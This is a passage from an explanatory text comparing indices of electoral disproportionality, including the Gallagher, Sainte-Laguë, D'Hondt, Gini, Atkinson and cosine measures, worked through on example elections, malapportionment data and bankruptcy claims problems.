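Gallagher called his index "a happy medium" between the Rae and Loosemore-Hanby indices, and it is exactly the square root of their product when all the gaps are equal. If n parties are each off by d points, the Rae index is d, the Loosemore-Hanby index is nd/2, and the Gallagher index is d√(n/2). When the gaps are unequal, the Gallagher index is higher than the square root of that product. It can never exceed the square root of the Lijphart index times the Loosemore-Hanby index, because the sum of the squared gaps is at most the largest gap times the sum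 of the gaps. For Luxembourg, the lower and upper limits are 4.2 and 6.2 (counting all nine rows for Rae), and the Gallagher index is 5.1. If only two parties are off, as under 3-1-1, the Gallagher index equals the Loosemore-Hanby index however many parties there are.

Squaring also makes the Gallagher index fall more when a large difference is corrected than when a small one is. *Measuring proportionality* gives an example in which parties A, B and C have 45, 40 and 15 per cent of the votes, and 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the seats. The Loosemore-Hanby index is 15 and the Gallagher index is 13.2. If A loses 2 percentage points of seat share, the Loosemore-Hanby index falls to 13 whether the seats go to B or to C. The Gallagher index falls to 11.4 if they go to B, which was 10 points short, but only to 11.8 if they go to C, which was 5 points short.

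### Is squaring worth it?

Kestelman thinks total disproportionality should not change when total over-representation stays the same, and gives an example from Britain's European Parliament election of 2004. The Conservatives had a surplus of 9.3 points and Labour one of 2.7. If two Conservative seats had gone to Labour instead, the surpluses would have been 6.6 and 5.4, and the same parties would have been short of seats by the same amounts. The Loosemore-Hanby index would have stayed at 14.7, but the Gallagher index would have fallen from 8.3 to 7.7.

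Someone who only wants to know how many seats are in the wrong place has no reason to treat a large surplus held by one party as worse than the same surplus split between two rivals. One can reasonably find the single large surplus more worrying, but that is a concern about the concentration of power.

Kestelman's other objection, from 1999, is harder to answer. Squaring makes the loss to under-represented voters look smaller when they are scattered among many small parties, as though they deserved less representation for failing to agree. In the earlier example, where 10 per cent of the votes went to parties without seats, the Gallagher index is 8.7 if one party has all those votes and 5.6 if ten parties share them, although the same number of voters go unrepresented.

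Political scientists have mostly preferred Gallagher's index. Lijphart did much to establish it when he used it in his 1994 study of 27 democracies, calling it the most "sensitive and faithful reflection" of disproportionality he knew. Taagepera and Grofman (2003), in *Mapping the Indices of Seats–Votes Disproportionality and Inter-Election Volatility*, also preferred it on balance, but thought its advantages over the Loosemore-Hanby index were small and debatable.

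The square root makes the Gallagher index hard to explain in public debate, because a value such as 5.14 is not a percentage of anything identifiable. In December 2016 a committee of Canada's House of Commons recommended that the government design an electoral system with a Gallagher index of 5 or less. The minister responsible, Maryam Monsef, had hoped for a specific system. According to Trinity College Dublin, she held up a sheet of paper with the formula in large print and complained that the committee had given her the Gallagher index instead.

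Thresholds like Canada's 5 are conventions. *Measuring proportionality* reports the same rule of thumb for both the Gallagher and Loosemore-Hanby indices, but notes that a lower limit might suit Gallagher's. The British commission of 1998 considered a Loosemore-Hanby index of 4 to 8 to be about as proportional as is normally practicable. Kestelman counts anything under 10 as fully proportional and 10 to 15 as semi-proportional. Luxembourg's election passes Kestelman's test, fails the commission's and exceeds the Canadian limit by 0.14, so a label such as "proportional" should always come with the index and limit used.

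### Two parties

With only two parties, the dispute disappears because all four indices are equal. If one party has a surplus of d points, the other has a deficit of d. Rae's average is (d + d)/2 = d, the Loosemore-Hanby index is the same, the Gallagher index is √((d² + d²)/2) = d, and the largest gap is d.

In 2016, for example, the Republicans won 53.3 per cent of North Carolina's votes for the US House of Representatives and 10 of its 13 seats, or 76.9 per cent (Aybas, Celebi and Dutt, 2026, *Representation in District-Based Elections*). Treated as a two-party contest, the election scores 23.6 on every index in the family.

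Aybas and colleagues compare congressional maps from 2002 to 2024 using one party's seat share minus its vote share. They find that maps drawn by legislatures under one party's control generally depart further from proportionality than maps drawn by courts or nonpartisan bodies. The sign of this gap shows which party gained, information that all four indices omit. North Carolina would have scored the same 23.6 if the surplus had gone to the Democrats. With more than two parties, no single gap describes the whole result, but it is easy to publish the signed gaps next to the index to show which parties gained.

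### The same gap for a large and a small party

Suppose one party wins 55 per cent of the seats with 50.1 per cent of the votes, and in another election a party wins 5 per cent of the seats with 0.1 per cent of the votes. Both have a surplus of 4.9 points, so both add the same amount to every index in this family. But the first party has 1.1 times its proportional share, while the second has 50 times. Gallagher, who gave this example, suspected that most people would call the first slightly over-represented and the second grossly so. These indices also give no special weight to a party that wins seats with no votes.

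The main weakness of these indices is that they discard each party's size when they subtract one share from the other. Averaging or squaring the differences does not help, because a party's size cannot be recovered from a difference such as the 4.9 between 50.1 and 55.

The usual defence of adding up differences in share is that members of parliament have one vote each. In a chamber of 100, a surplus of 4.9 points is about five votes on every bill, whichever party holds them. *Measuring proportionality* adds that giving a party 40 per cent of the seats instead of 44 is more likely to affect coalition formation than giving one 10 per cent instead of 11, although both parties lose one eleventh of their share. Kestelman agrees that absolute differences are what matter politically.

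The defence works for counting votes but less well for influence. A party that moves from 48 to 53 per cent of the seats gains a majority and no longer needs other parties, whereas the same 5-point gain, from 0.1 to 5.1 per cent, may leave a party irrelevant or give it the balance of power. Laakso (1980), in *Electoral Justice as a Criterion for Different Systems of Proportional Representation*, tried to measure this difference. He applied the Loosemore-Hanby formula twice to nine Finnish elections between 1945 and 1972, recalculating the seats under several apportionment methods. He first compared vote shares with seat shares, then replaced each party's seat share with its Shapley value in a parliament that decides by simple majority.

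The average gap between votes and seats was at most 6.0 per cent, while the average gap between votes and power ranged from 16.9 per cent under Sainte-Laguë to 30.0 per cent under D'Hondt without electoral alliances. A parliament can therefore be close to proportional in seats but far from it in power. This weakens the argument that equal gaps have equal political effects, but it does not support using ratios instead, because an index based on ratios of seats to votes would not measure the difference in power either.

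Outside parliaments, the defence depends on what the participants are dividing. If they are dividing money, a euro is worth the same whoever holds it, and the Loosemore-Hanby index is the share of the money that would have to change hands to match the entitlements. But some rewards can be copied, like the program in the hospital example. When all three hospitals receive the same program, their shares are equal while their entitlements are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which gives an index of 16.7. No transfer could correct this, because giving A a worse program would not improve C's.

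## Indices that compare ratios of seats to votes

An index can account for a party's size by starting from its advantage ratio, which is its seat share divided by its vote share. The French mathematician André Sainte-Laguë took this approach in 1910, aiming to give every voter equal representation. If we divide a party's seats equally among its voters, each voter gets a fraction of a seat. In a perfectly proportional parliament, that fraction is the same for every party's voters.

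To measure how far a result is from this ideal, take each party's seats per vote and subtract the seats per vote of the whole parliament. Square the difference, multiply it by the party's votes so that every voter counts once, and add up the results. If seats and votes are both shares, the figure for the whole parliament is 1, and the Sainte-Laguë index is

Σ vᵢ (sᵢ/vᵢ − 1)² = Σ (sᵢ − vᵢ)² / vᵢ

The two forms are equal because sᵢ/vᵢ − 1 = (sᵢ − vᵢ)/vᵢ. Squaring this puts vᵢ² in the denominator, and the vᵢ in front cancels one factor of vᵢ.

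In the five-seat example, the 3-1-1 allocation gives A exactly its share, so A adds nothing to the index. B adds 8²/28 = 2.3 and C adds 8²/12 = 5.3, for an index of 7.6. B and C are both 8 percentage points away from their shares, but C's gap counts for more than twice as much because C has less than half as many voters. Under 4-1-0, A, B and C add 6.7, 2.3 and 12.0, for an index of 21.0.

The change of emphasis is just as clear in Luxembourg's 1979 election, where the Sainte-Laguë index is 6.17. The largest party's surplus of 4.3 points accounts for 35 per cent of the sum of squared gaps in the Gallagher index but only 8 per cent of the Sainte-Laguë index. The largest contribution to the Sainte-Laguë index comes from the Enrôlés de Force, who had 4.6 per cent of the votes and 1.7 per cent of the seats.

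### Chi-squared and the missing upper limit

Hanretty notes that the formula for the Sainte-Laguë index resembles chi-squared, which statisticians use to measure how well a set of counts fits a prediction. Pearson's version squares the gap between each observed count and the expected one, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. If the seats are the observed counts and the quotas are the expected ones, chi-squared for 3-1-1 is 0.4²/1.4 + 0.4²/0.6 = 0.38. This equals the Sainte-Laguë index, 0.076 as a fraction, multiplied by the five seats. Researchers use a chi-squared test to check whether chance could explain the gaps, but apportionment methods do not hand out seats by chance, so significance levels are meaningless here.

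Voters' average advantage ratio is always 1, so the index can be read more usefully as the variance of that ratio across voters. For 3-1-1, the square root of 0.076 is 0.28, so the standard deviation of voters' representation is 28 per cent of the average.

Published values of the index use several scales. *Asymptotic bias of some election methods* (2011) gives a version called the Sainte-Laguë divergence, which squares gaps in numbers of seats rather than gaps in shares. This change multiplies the index by the square of the number of seats, so 3-1-1 scores 1.9.

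The index has no upper limit. For a given set of votes, it is highest if the smallest party takes every seat. It would then be 733 in the five-seat example, where the smallest party has 12 per cent of the votes, and 9,900 in an election where the smallest has 1 per cent. If a party wins a seat with no votes, the index is infinite. Gallagher saw the lack of an upper limit as a handicap, because a value of 6.2 has a clear position between 0 and 100 but not between 0 and infinity. In his data for 1979 to 1989, country averages ranged from 1.3 in West Germany to 23.5 in the United Kingdom, and the overall average was 7.3.

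He also found a strong argument for the Sainte-Laguë index, which is that a party that wins no seats cannot change which division of seats among the other parties is more proportional. Suppose that a third party wins 10 new votes and no seats in the earlier election, where two parties have 68 and 22 votes and there are two seats. By the Loosemore-Hanby index, giving both seats to the largest party is more proportional before the third party enters (24.4 against 25.6), but giving one seat to each of the original parties is more proportional afterwards (28 against 32). By the Sainte-Laguë index, giving both seats to the largest party is more proportional in both cases.

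### The highest ratio

The D'Hondt index is the highest advantage ratio of any party. Its minimum is 1, under exact proportionality, and it is also infinite if a party wins a seat with no votes. The table includes a third index, equal proportions, which is explained below.

| Allocation | Sainte-Laguë | D'Hondt | Equal proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-1-1 | 7.6 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| 3-2-0 | 17.1 | 1.43 | infinite |
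| 4-1-0 | 21.0 | 1.33 | infinite |

The Sainte-Laguë and D'Hondt indices use the same ratios but rank the three allocations in opposite orders. The D'Hondt index depends only on the highest ratio, which under 3-1-1 is that of C's voters, who have 1.67 times their share. Under 4-1-0 the same voters have no seats, and this accounts for 12 of the 21 points on the Sainte-Laguë index. A ratio of zero can never be the highest, so the D'Hondt index reflects their loss only through A's gain.

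This matters most when many parties share the gain. Suppose parties with 12 per cent of the votes win no seats and the others divide the seats in exact proportion to their votes. Each of the others has a ratio of seats to votes of 100/88, or 1.14, which is closer to proportionality than the average of 1.23 in Gallagher's data. But the Sainte-Laguë index is 13.6, nearly twice its average.

This ratio has a meaning for the whole electorate, although Gallagher wrote that the D'Hondt method minimises only this one ratio and not any overall error. Dividing the seat shares under 4-1-0 by 1.33 gives 60 for A, 15 for B and 0 for C. None of these exceeds the party's vote share (60, 28 and 12), so 75 per cent of voters can be grouped so that their votes are exactly proportional to the seats. The other 25 per cent are left over. If δ is the D'Hondt index, the share left over is always 1 − 1/δ, which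 gives 30 per cent under 3-2-0 and 40 per cent under 3-1-1. A low D'Hondt index therefore means that a large part of the electorate has exactly proportional representation.

### Votes per seat

The equal proportions index goes back to the American mathematician Edward Huntington, who argued in 1921 that inequality should be relative. The numbers 100 and 105 are more nearly equal than 2 and 3, he wrote, because the gap is 5 per cent in one case and 50 per cent in the other. Gallagher turned Huntington's error term into an index for parties:

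√( Σ vᵢ²/sᵢ − 100 )

The expression under the root equals Σ (sᵢ − vᵢ)²/sᵢ. This is the Sainte-Laguë formula with the seat share in the denominator instead of the vote share, so the index measures how unequal the parties are in votes per seat. A party with votes but no seats makes the index infinite. Nearly every election has such a party, so nearly every election would have the same score. Gallagher dismissed the index as valueless for his purposes. It still works for the American states, because each has at least one seat in the House.

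### Small vote shares

Any index that divides by the vote share can become very large when that share is small. In the earlier example, two parties each had a surplus of 4.9 percentage points. The one that won 55 per cent of the seats with 50.1 per cent of the votes adds 4.9²/50.1, or 0.48, to the Sainte-Laguë index. The one that won 5 per cent of the seats with 0.1 per cent of the votes adds 4.9²/0.1, or 240, which is 500 times as much and ten times the British average for the whole index.

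Only surpluses can have this effect, because a party that is short of seats never adds more than its own vote share.

The D'Hondt index is more easily distorted, because it ignores how many people voted for the party with the highest ratio. In Italy's 1983 election, the Val d'Aosta Union's single seat gave an index of 2.09, the highest of Gallagher's 82. This means that 52 per cent of Italian votes would be left over, outside the exactly represented group. The same seat adds only 0.09 to the Sainte-Laguë index, because so few people voted for the party.

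Gallagher pointed out that the D'Hondt index would still have been 2.09 if the rest of the result had been almost perfectly proportional, with one other party winning no seats on 0.083 per cent of the votes and every remaining party receiving exactly its share. The Sainte-Laguë index would then have been 0.17.

A tiny party substantially affects the Sainte-Laguë index only if it wins many seats or has almost no votes. The effect can be large when the votes come from a ballot that the party mostly did not contest, like the Scottish Greens' constituency votes in 2026, or when a player with a near-zero Shapley value receives a substantial reward.

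The simplest way to reduce the sensitivity is Gallagher's 5 per cent floor for the D'Hondt index. It lowers Italy's average over three elections from 1.81, the worst in his data, to 1.08, and Switzerland's from 1.50 to 1.12. The index's correlations with the Loosemore-Hanby, Gallagher, Rae and Sainte-Laguë indices rise from between 0.42 and 0.51 to between 0.77 and 0.83. But the floor causes trouble with parties close to the line, such as Austria's Freedom Party, and it would also exclude the ratio of a party that won a fifth of the seats with 4.9 per cent of the votes.

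Another repair is to change the weights. Gallagher considered an index based on the modified Sainte-Laguë method, which divides a party's vote share by 1.4 if that share is smaller than one seat's share of the parliament. In the five-seat example, the index would treat C's 12 per cent of the votes as 8.6 per cent. The score of 3-1-1 would rise from 7.6 to 17.5, and 3-2-0 would become the most proportional of the three allocations, with a score of 13.7. Gallagher rejected this index as a measure of proportionality because the modification is meant to make it harder for small parties to win seats.

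Pooling small parties can lower the Sainte-Laguë index in any election, and here it may hide the problem completely. If the party with 0.1 per cent of the votes and 5 per cent of the seats is put in the same row as seatless parties that together have 4.9 per cent of the votes, the row adds nothing to the index, whereas the same parties listed separately would add 245.

### Voters as the unit

The Sainte-Laguë index may not need repair. Renwick, in *Was the 2015 election the most disproportional ever?*, argues that the gap between a party's shares of seats and votes should be judged relative to the party's size. In Britain's 2010 election the Liberal Democrats won 8.8 per cent of the seats with 23.0 per cent of the votes. In 2015 the UK Independence Party (UKIP) won 0.15 per cent of the seats with 12.6 per cent of the votes. The Liberal Democrats had the larger gap, so they add more to the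 Loosemore-Hanby and Gallagher indices. But they won 38 per cent of their proportional share of seats, while UKIP won about 1 per cent of its share. UKIP adds more to the Sainte-Laguë index, 12.3 compared with 8.8 for the Liberal Democrats.

Renwick asked Facebook friends about a less extreme version of the comparison, and most who answered thought the UKIP type of result was more unfair, though Renwick notes that the test was unscientific. The 2015 election as a whole was Britain's most disproportional since 1945 on the Sainte-Laguë index, but only the eighth most disproportional on Gallagher's. Renwick tentatively prefers the Sainte-Laguë index as a measure of disproportionality in itself, but thinks the other two are better guides to how disproportionality affects government, since they give more weight to the largest party's surplus.

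The usual reply to the complaint about small parties is that the index weights every voter equally, so the party with 0.1 per cent of the votes gets no extra weight for being small. Each of its voters has 50 times the average representation, and the index multiplies the squared distance of that ratio from 1 by the party's share of the votes, which gives 0.001 × 49² = 2.4, or 240 per cent.

Lauwers and Van Puyenbroeck (2008) explain in *Minimally Disproportional Representation* that counting parties equally would cause a different problem, because the plain average of the parties' ratios is generally not the ratio for the whole parliament. Under 3-1-1 the ratios are 1.00, 0.71 and 1.67. Their plain average is 1.13, so the typical party appears over-represented, but their average weighted by votes is exactly 1. Huntington's method has a related weakness, because it compares the ratios of two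 states without considering how many people live in each. Van Puyenbroeck argues in *Proportional representation, Gini coefficients, and the principle of transfers* that standard ideas about inequality are consistent when the unit is the individual voter but inconsistent when it is the party.

This is a good reason to weight ratios by votes, but it does not by itself justify the Sainte-Laguë index. If we weight the absolute distances from 1 instead of the squared ones, we get

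Σ vᵢ |sᵢ/vᵢ − 1| = Σ |sᵢ − vᵢ|

which is twice the Loosemore-Hanby index. That index therefore counts every voter once too, and the real disagreement is about squaring. Compare one voter who has 50 times the average representation with 49 voters who have twice the average. Their absolute distances from 1 both add up to 49. Their squared distances add up to 2,401 for the one voter and 49 for the group. Someone who accepts the 240 points has to believe that concentrated privilege is much worse than the same excess spread over many people, which is a reasonable view of fairness between voters.

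### Power divergences

Squaring is one setting of a more general formula, in which α can be any number:

D(α) = [ Σ vᵢ (sᵢ/vᵢ)^α − 1 ] / [ α(α − 1) ]

The shares here are fractions. Statisticians call the members of this family power divergences or α-divergences, and economists use them to measure income inequality under the name of generalised entropy. At α = 2 the formula gives half the Sainte-Laguë index, a case that *Differential Geometrical Theory of Statistics* (2016) lists as Pearson's chi-squared. At α = −1 it gives half the square of the equal proportions index. At 0 and 1 the denominator is zero, but the formula approaches Σ vᵢ ln(vᵢ/sᵢ) and Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/vᵢ), two entropy measures that the economist Henri Theil brought into the study of inequality. (Lauwers and Van Puyenbroeck prove that each value of α also has a matching divisor method.)

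The values below are multiplied by 100:

| α | Related measure | 3-1-1 | 4-1-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Half of Sainte-Laguë | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| 1 | Theil, weighted by seats | 3.5 | 16.3 |
| ½ | Treats votes and seats alike | 3.4 | 28.2 |
| 0 | Theil, weighted by votes | 3.3 | infinite |
| −1 | Half the square of equal proportions | 3.2 | infinite |

As α falls, the score of 3-1-1 hardly changes, while that of 4-1-0 rises quickly. This is because C has no seats in 4-1-0, and a party without seats adds its vote share divided by α to the score. C's 12 per cent adds 6 points at α = 2, 12 points at α = 1 and 24 points at α = ½. The choice of α therefore determines how heavily the index counts leaving a party's voters without seats.

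Raising α makes high ratios count for more, and when α is very large only the highest ratio matters, as in the D'Hondt index. In the example, 3-1-1 has the lowest score of the three allocations until α reaches about 5.3. Then 3-2-0 has the lowest until about 10.3, and 4-1-0 after that.

Lauwers and Van Puyenbroeck single out α = ½ because it is the only value at which swapping votes and seats leaves the score unchanged. Huntington wanted seats per vote and votes per seat to be as nearly equal as possible at the same time, and thought that the method of equal proportions achieved this, but when the ratios are weighted by voters, only α = ½ does.

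Researchers have used the family mainly to study malapportionment, the mismatch between districts' seats and their populations. Wada and Kamahara (2018), in *Studying malapportionment using α-divergence*, applied it to 73 countries and linked its versions to different philosophies of apportionment. Kamahara, Wada and Kasuya (2021), in *Malapportionment in Space and Time*, covered 440 elections in 112 countries with α = 0, which they call impartial and unbiased. With this value, the index is infinite if any party or district has no seats. Districts normally have at least one, but the index would be useless for most party results.

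Kamahara and colleagues illustrate the divergence's advantage with four states that have 1,000, 4,000, 15,000 and 80,000 people and share six seats. The smallest and largest states always get one seat each, and the middle two divide the other four. The Loosemore-Hanby formula gives 63.3 per cent whether the middle states split their seats 3-1, 2-2 or 1-3, because both have at least their proportional share in every case. The divergence falls from 1.11 to 1.02 and 0.99 as seats move to the larger of the two. This is an improvement, but it does not depend on setting α to 0, since the Sainte-Laguë index also falls, and much more steeply, from 825 to 533 and 417. In the data on actual elections, the Loosemore-Hanby formula and the divergence are strongly correlated, and Kamahara and colleagues accept that the simpler Loosemore-Hanby formula may be enough to measure the overall level of malapportionment.

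The better argument for α = 0 is that the total splits exactly into two parts. One measures how unequally a country divides seats between its states. The other measures how unequally each state draws its own districts, weighting each state by its share of the population. In the United States, malapportionment fell sharply in the 1960s, a change often called the reapportionment revolution. Kamahara and colleagues find that the inequality had been mostly between districts in the same state, so the change was mainly in how states drew their districts. In Japan, between 1963 and 1967, the division of seats between prefectures became fairer while the districts inside them became slightly less fair.

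*A unified approach to measuring unequal representation* (2024) extends this accounting to parties. It splits the total inequality among voters either by where they live, into malapportionment and wasted votes, or by which party they support, into disproportionality between parties and unequal representation among supporters of the same party. Applied to Japan, the method shows that this inequality within parties helped sustain the Liberal Democratic Party's advantage in seats.

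## Indices taken from inequality measurement and geometry

An index that compares ratios of seats to votes measures disproportionality as inequality between voters. Economists usually draw inequality as a Lorenz curve, which Max Lorenz proposed in 1905. The curve shows what share of all income the poorest 10 per cent of people receive, the poorest 20 per cent, and so on. Pretolani (2014), in *Apportionments with minimum Gini index of disproportionality*, applies the curve to elections by treating a party's seats as wealth that its voters share equally.

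### The Lorenz curve and the Gini index

Take the five-seat example again, with votes of 60, 28 and 12 per cent and the 4-1-0 allocation. C's voters are the poorest, with an advantage ratio of 0, followed by B's with 0.71 and A's with 1.33. Adding the parties in that order gives the points of the curve, which straight lines then connect:

| Parties included | Share of votes | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|
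| None | 0% | 0% |
| C | 12% | 0% |
| C and B | 40% | 20% |
| C, B and A | 100% | 100% |

Under exact proportionality, the curve would be a diagonal line. The Gini index is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal. The area under the diagonal is ½, so the index is 1 minus twice the area under the curve. Each party adds to the area under the curve its vote share times the average height of the curve over that share, which is 0.12 × 0 for C, 0.28 × 0.1 for B and 0.60 × 0.6 for A. These add up to 0.388, so the Gini index is 1 − 2 × 0.388 = 0.224, or 22.4 per cent.

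De Mouzon, Laurent and Le Breton (2022), in *“One Man, One Vote” Part 2*, give a formula that needs no drawing:

G = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢ vⱼ |sᵢ/vᵢ − sⱼ/vⱼ|

This is half the average difference in advantage ratio between two voters picked at random.

The curve's largest vertical distance from the diagonal is the Loosemore-Hanby index, which is 20 points here, at 40 per cent of the votes. The curve also shows the size of the smallest group of voters whose parties hold half the seats, a measure that Dauer and Kelsay introduced in 1955. Under 4-1-0 each of A's voters has 1.33 times the average representation, so this group is 37.5 per cent of the electorate.

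| Allocation | Gini | Loosemore-Hanby | Smallest group with half the seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-1-1 | 12.8 | 8 | 42% |
| 3-2-0 | 19.2 | 12 | 38% |
| 4-1-0 | 22.4 | 20 | 37.5% |

If one allocation's curve is never below another's, and is above it somewhere, the first *Lorenz-dominates* the second and is at least as equal on every index that respects the order of the curves. Neither 3-1-1 nor 4-1-0 dominates the other. The least represented 40 per cent of voters have 32 per cent of the seats under 3-1-1 and 20 per cent under 4-1-0, but the best represented 12 per cent also have more under 3-1-1 (20 per cent against 16). The curves cross at 76 per cent of the votes. The D'Hondt index, which depends only on the steepest part of the curve, can therefore rank the allocations in the opposite order from the Gini index.

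De Mouzon and colleagues accept an index only if it never reverses the ranking given by Lorenz curves that do not cross. The Gallagher index fails this test because it falls when a party without seats splits into several, while the curve stays the same. They also reject the Loosemore-Hanby index for failing the test. This seems mistaken, because that index is the largest distance between the curve and the diagonal, which cannot grow when the curve moves closer to the diagonal everywhere. In their data on French elections and the US Electoral College, the curves did not cross in almost every comparison, so the choice among indices that pass the test mattered little.

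The curve is easy to draw wrongly. Colignatus (2017), in *Two conditions for the application of Lorenz curve and Gini coefficient*, insists on ordering parties by their ratio of seats to votes and including the votes of parties that won no seats. If we order the parties under 3-1-1 by size instead, C comes first with a surplus of 8 points, B's deficit of 8 points then cancels it, and the index is 3.2 per cent instead of 12.8. When the curve is drawn correctly, the Gini index is 3.6 per cent for the Dutch election of 2017 and above 40 per cent for the French election of that year, which was held in single-seat districts.

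A second source of confusion is the choice of unit. Dniestrzański (2015), in *The Gini Coefficient as a Measure of Disproportionality*, computed three Gini indices for the division of the European Parliament's 751 seats among 28 member states in 2014. The index is 0.31 for seats per inhabitant if every state counts equally, 0.19 for inhabitants per seat, and 0.17 if every citizen counts equally. Malta has about twelve times as many seats per inhabitant as Germany, which raises the index far more when states count equally than when citizens do.

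Dniestrzański concludes that the Gini index cannot strictly measure disproportionality, because swapping the two lists changes the result. That objection applies only to the versions that count states equally. The formula above equals ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢvⱼ − sⱼvᵢ|, which does not change when votes and seats are swapped.

### Atkinson's index and lost welfare

The Gini index has a built-in judgment about how bad different inequalities are. In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed an income index that leaves this judgment to the user, and Borooah (2002), in *The Proportionality of Electoral Systems*, adapted Atkinson's index to elections.

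The idea is that people gain less and less from each extra unit of income, or here of representation. An unequal division then produces less total welfare than an equal one. One can ask what level of representation, if every voter had it, would give the same welfare as the actual division. The index is the percentage by which that level falls short of the average. Since the average advantage ratio across voters is 1, the version that weights parties by their votes is

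A(ε) = 1 − [ Σ vᵢ (sᵢ/vᵢ)^(1−ε) ]^(1/(1−ε))

The parameter ε expresses aversion to inequality. If ε is zero, the index is zero however unequal the ratios are. At ε = 1, the formula becomes 1 minus the weighted geometric mean of the ratios. As ε grows without limit, the index approaches 1 minus the lowest ratio, so it depends only on the worst-represented voters.

With ε = ½, the square roots of the ratios for 4-1-0 are 1.155 for A, 0.845 for B and 0 for C. Their average, weighted by votes, is 0.929, and squaring it gives 0.864. The index is therefore 13.6 per cent, which is the share of all representation that someone with this degree of aversion would give up to have the rest divided equally among voters. For 3-1-1 the index is only 1.7 per cent.

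Borooah applied the index to Irish general elections from 1923 to 1997. He also suggested another reading, in which a disproportional system works as if the parties had won vote shares different from their real ones.

The choice of ε matters a great deal when some parties win no seats. In the earlier case where such parties have 12 per cent of the votes and the others divide the seats in exact proportion, the formula reduces to 1 − 0.88^(ε/(1−ε)):

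| ε | Welfare lost |
|---|---|
| ¼ | 4% |
| ½ | 12% |
| ¾ | 32% |
| 0.9 | 68% |
| 1 or more | 100% |

In most elections, then, only values below 1 are of any use, and within that range the user can get nearly any answer.

De Mouzon and colleagues note that Atkinson's indices rank results in the same way as the power divergences, with α equal to 1 − ε. Atkinson's version therefore adds only a unit, the share of representation lost. The Sainte-Laguë index, at α = 2, would need ε = −1, which is outside the permitted range. Anyone who accepts the welfare argument in this form has to give more weight to under-represented voters than the Sainte-Laguë index does.

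De Mouzon and colleagues describe a case where it is reasonable to treat seats as something voters consume. Suppose a legislature divides a budget among districts in proportion to their seats, and each district shares its money equally among its residents. The advantage ratios are then proportional to the residents' benefits. De Mouzon and colleagues cite Ansolabehere and Snyder, who calculated that equalising the population of American districts moved about $7 billion a year in state transfers from formerly over-represented counties to under-represented ones. This is good support for using the index on districts, but weaker support for using it on parties, whose voters usually live all over the country.

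In *The unequal treatment of voters under a single transferable vote*, a later paper on voters' influence, Borooah (2007) measures welfare as the average multiplied by 1 minus the index. With seats the average ratio is always 1, so a lower index always means higher welfare. With rewards that can be copied, the average can change. In the hospital example, payoffs of (4, 8, 12) give each hospital twice its Shapley value. If all three receive the program worth 12 instead, the ratios are 6, 3 and 2. The index rises, but no hospital is worse off and two are better off, so welfare rises too, whatever the value of ε.

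### The angle between two lists

A list of numbers can also be drawn as an arrow, with one dimension for each party. Votes and seats are proportional when their arrows point in the same direction, and the angle between them measures the deviation. Its cosine is

cos θ = Σ vᵢsᵢ / ( √Σvᵢ² · √Σsᵢ² )

For 4-1-0, the numerator is 60·4 + 28·1 + 12·0 = 268. The arrows are √4,528 = 67.3 and √17 = 4.12 long, so the cosine is 0.966 and the angle is 15.0 degrees. The angle is 13.4 degrees for 3-2-0 and 9.7 degrees for 3-1-1, so the three allocations rank in the same order as on the Gini index. A cosine of 1 (0 degrees) means exact proportionality, and a cosine of 0 (90 degrees) means all the seats went to parties without votes.

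This calculation used percentages for votes and counts for seats. The units can differ because the cosine depends only on the directions of the two arrows. Multiplying either list by a positive constant changes its arrow's length but not its direction.

The cosine's independence from scale is only a convenience for seats, but it suits copied rewards, which have no fixed total. Payoffs equal to the hospitals' Shapley values, (2, 4, 6), and payoffs twice as high both have a cosine of 1 with those values. If every hospital receives the program worth 12, the cosine is 0.926 and the angle is 22.2 degrees.

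Indices based on shares also ignore scale, since they divide each list by its total. But that division fails if the total is zero, which can happen when some Shapley values are negative. With values of 1 and −1, for example, the shares are undefined, although the cosine can still be computed.

The sine of the angle is the distance from the actual payoffs to the closest multiple of the Shapley values, divided by the length of the payoff vector. For three payoffs of 12, the closest multiple is 2.57 times the Shapley values, or (5.1, 10.3, 15.4), and the distance is 38 per cent of the vector's length. The hospitals could not provide the payoff of 15.4, because their best program is worth only 12.

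Because the cosine ignores scale, it can also hide payoffs that are far too low. Payoffs of (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) have a perfect cosine, although the hospitals could make programs worth 3, 6 and 9 on their own. Anyone who uses the cosine for rewards should also report the payoffs.

The cosine satisfies a formal list of desirable properties, according to *Measuring disproportionality, volatility and malapportionment* (2009). In the working paper *Comparing votes and seats with cosine, sine and sign*, Colignatus (2017) considers the plain angle θ too insensitive to deviations that people care about. He proposes 10·√(sin θ), with a minus sign if seats tend to fall as votes rise. The three allocations then score 4.1, 4.8 and 5.1 out of a maximum of 10. The square root makes small deviations easier to see without changing their order.

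### Dividing an estate that is too small

When a firm goes bankrupt, its creditors usually claim more than it has left. Economists call this a *claims problem*. A solution divides everything that is left among the creditors, awarding each one between zero and their full claim. The claims correspond to votes in an election, and the awards to seats.

Suppose four creditors claim 3, 4, 5 and 6 million euros, and the estate is 9 million. Proportional division pays each creditor half of their claim. The *constrained equal awards* rule pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim. Under the *constrained equal losses* rule, everyone loses the same amount, except that nobody gets less than zero.

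| Rule | Claim of 3 | Claim of 4 | Claim of 5 | Claim of 6 | Signed index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Equal awards | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | −0.139 |
| Equal losses | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 3.75 | +0.139 |

The index in the last column, the *signed proportionality deviation index*, comes from *Deviation from proportionality and Lorenz-domination for claims problems* (Mirás Calvo, Núñez Lugilde and colleagues, 2022). The paper adapts the Gini index by plotting the cumulative share of the awards against the cumulative share of the claims, starting with the smallest claim. The index is again 1 minus twice the area under the curve.

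Under equal awards, the smallest creditor has 3/18 of the claims and 1/4 of the money, the smallest two have 7/18 and 1/2, and the smallest three have 12/18 and 3/4. Twice the area under the curve is

(3/18)(0 + ¼) + (4/18)(¼ + ½) + (5/18)(½ + ¾) + (6/18)(¾ + 1) = 41/36

so the index is 1 − 41/36 = −5/36, or −0.139. By comparison, the Loosemore-Hanby index is 11.1 per cent, because 1 of the 9 million would have to move from the two smaller creditors to the two larger ones.

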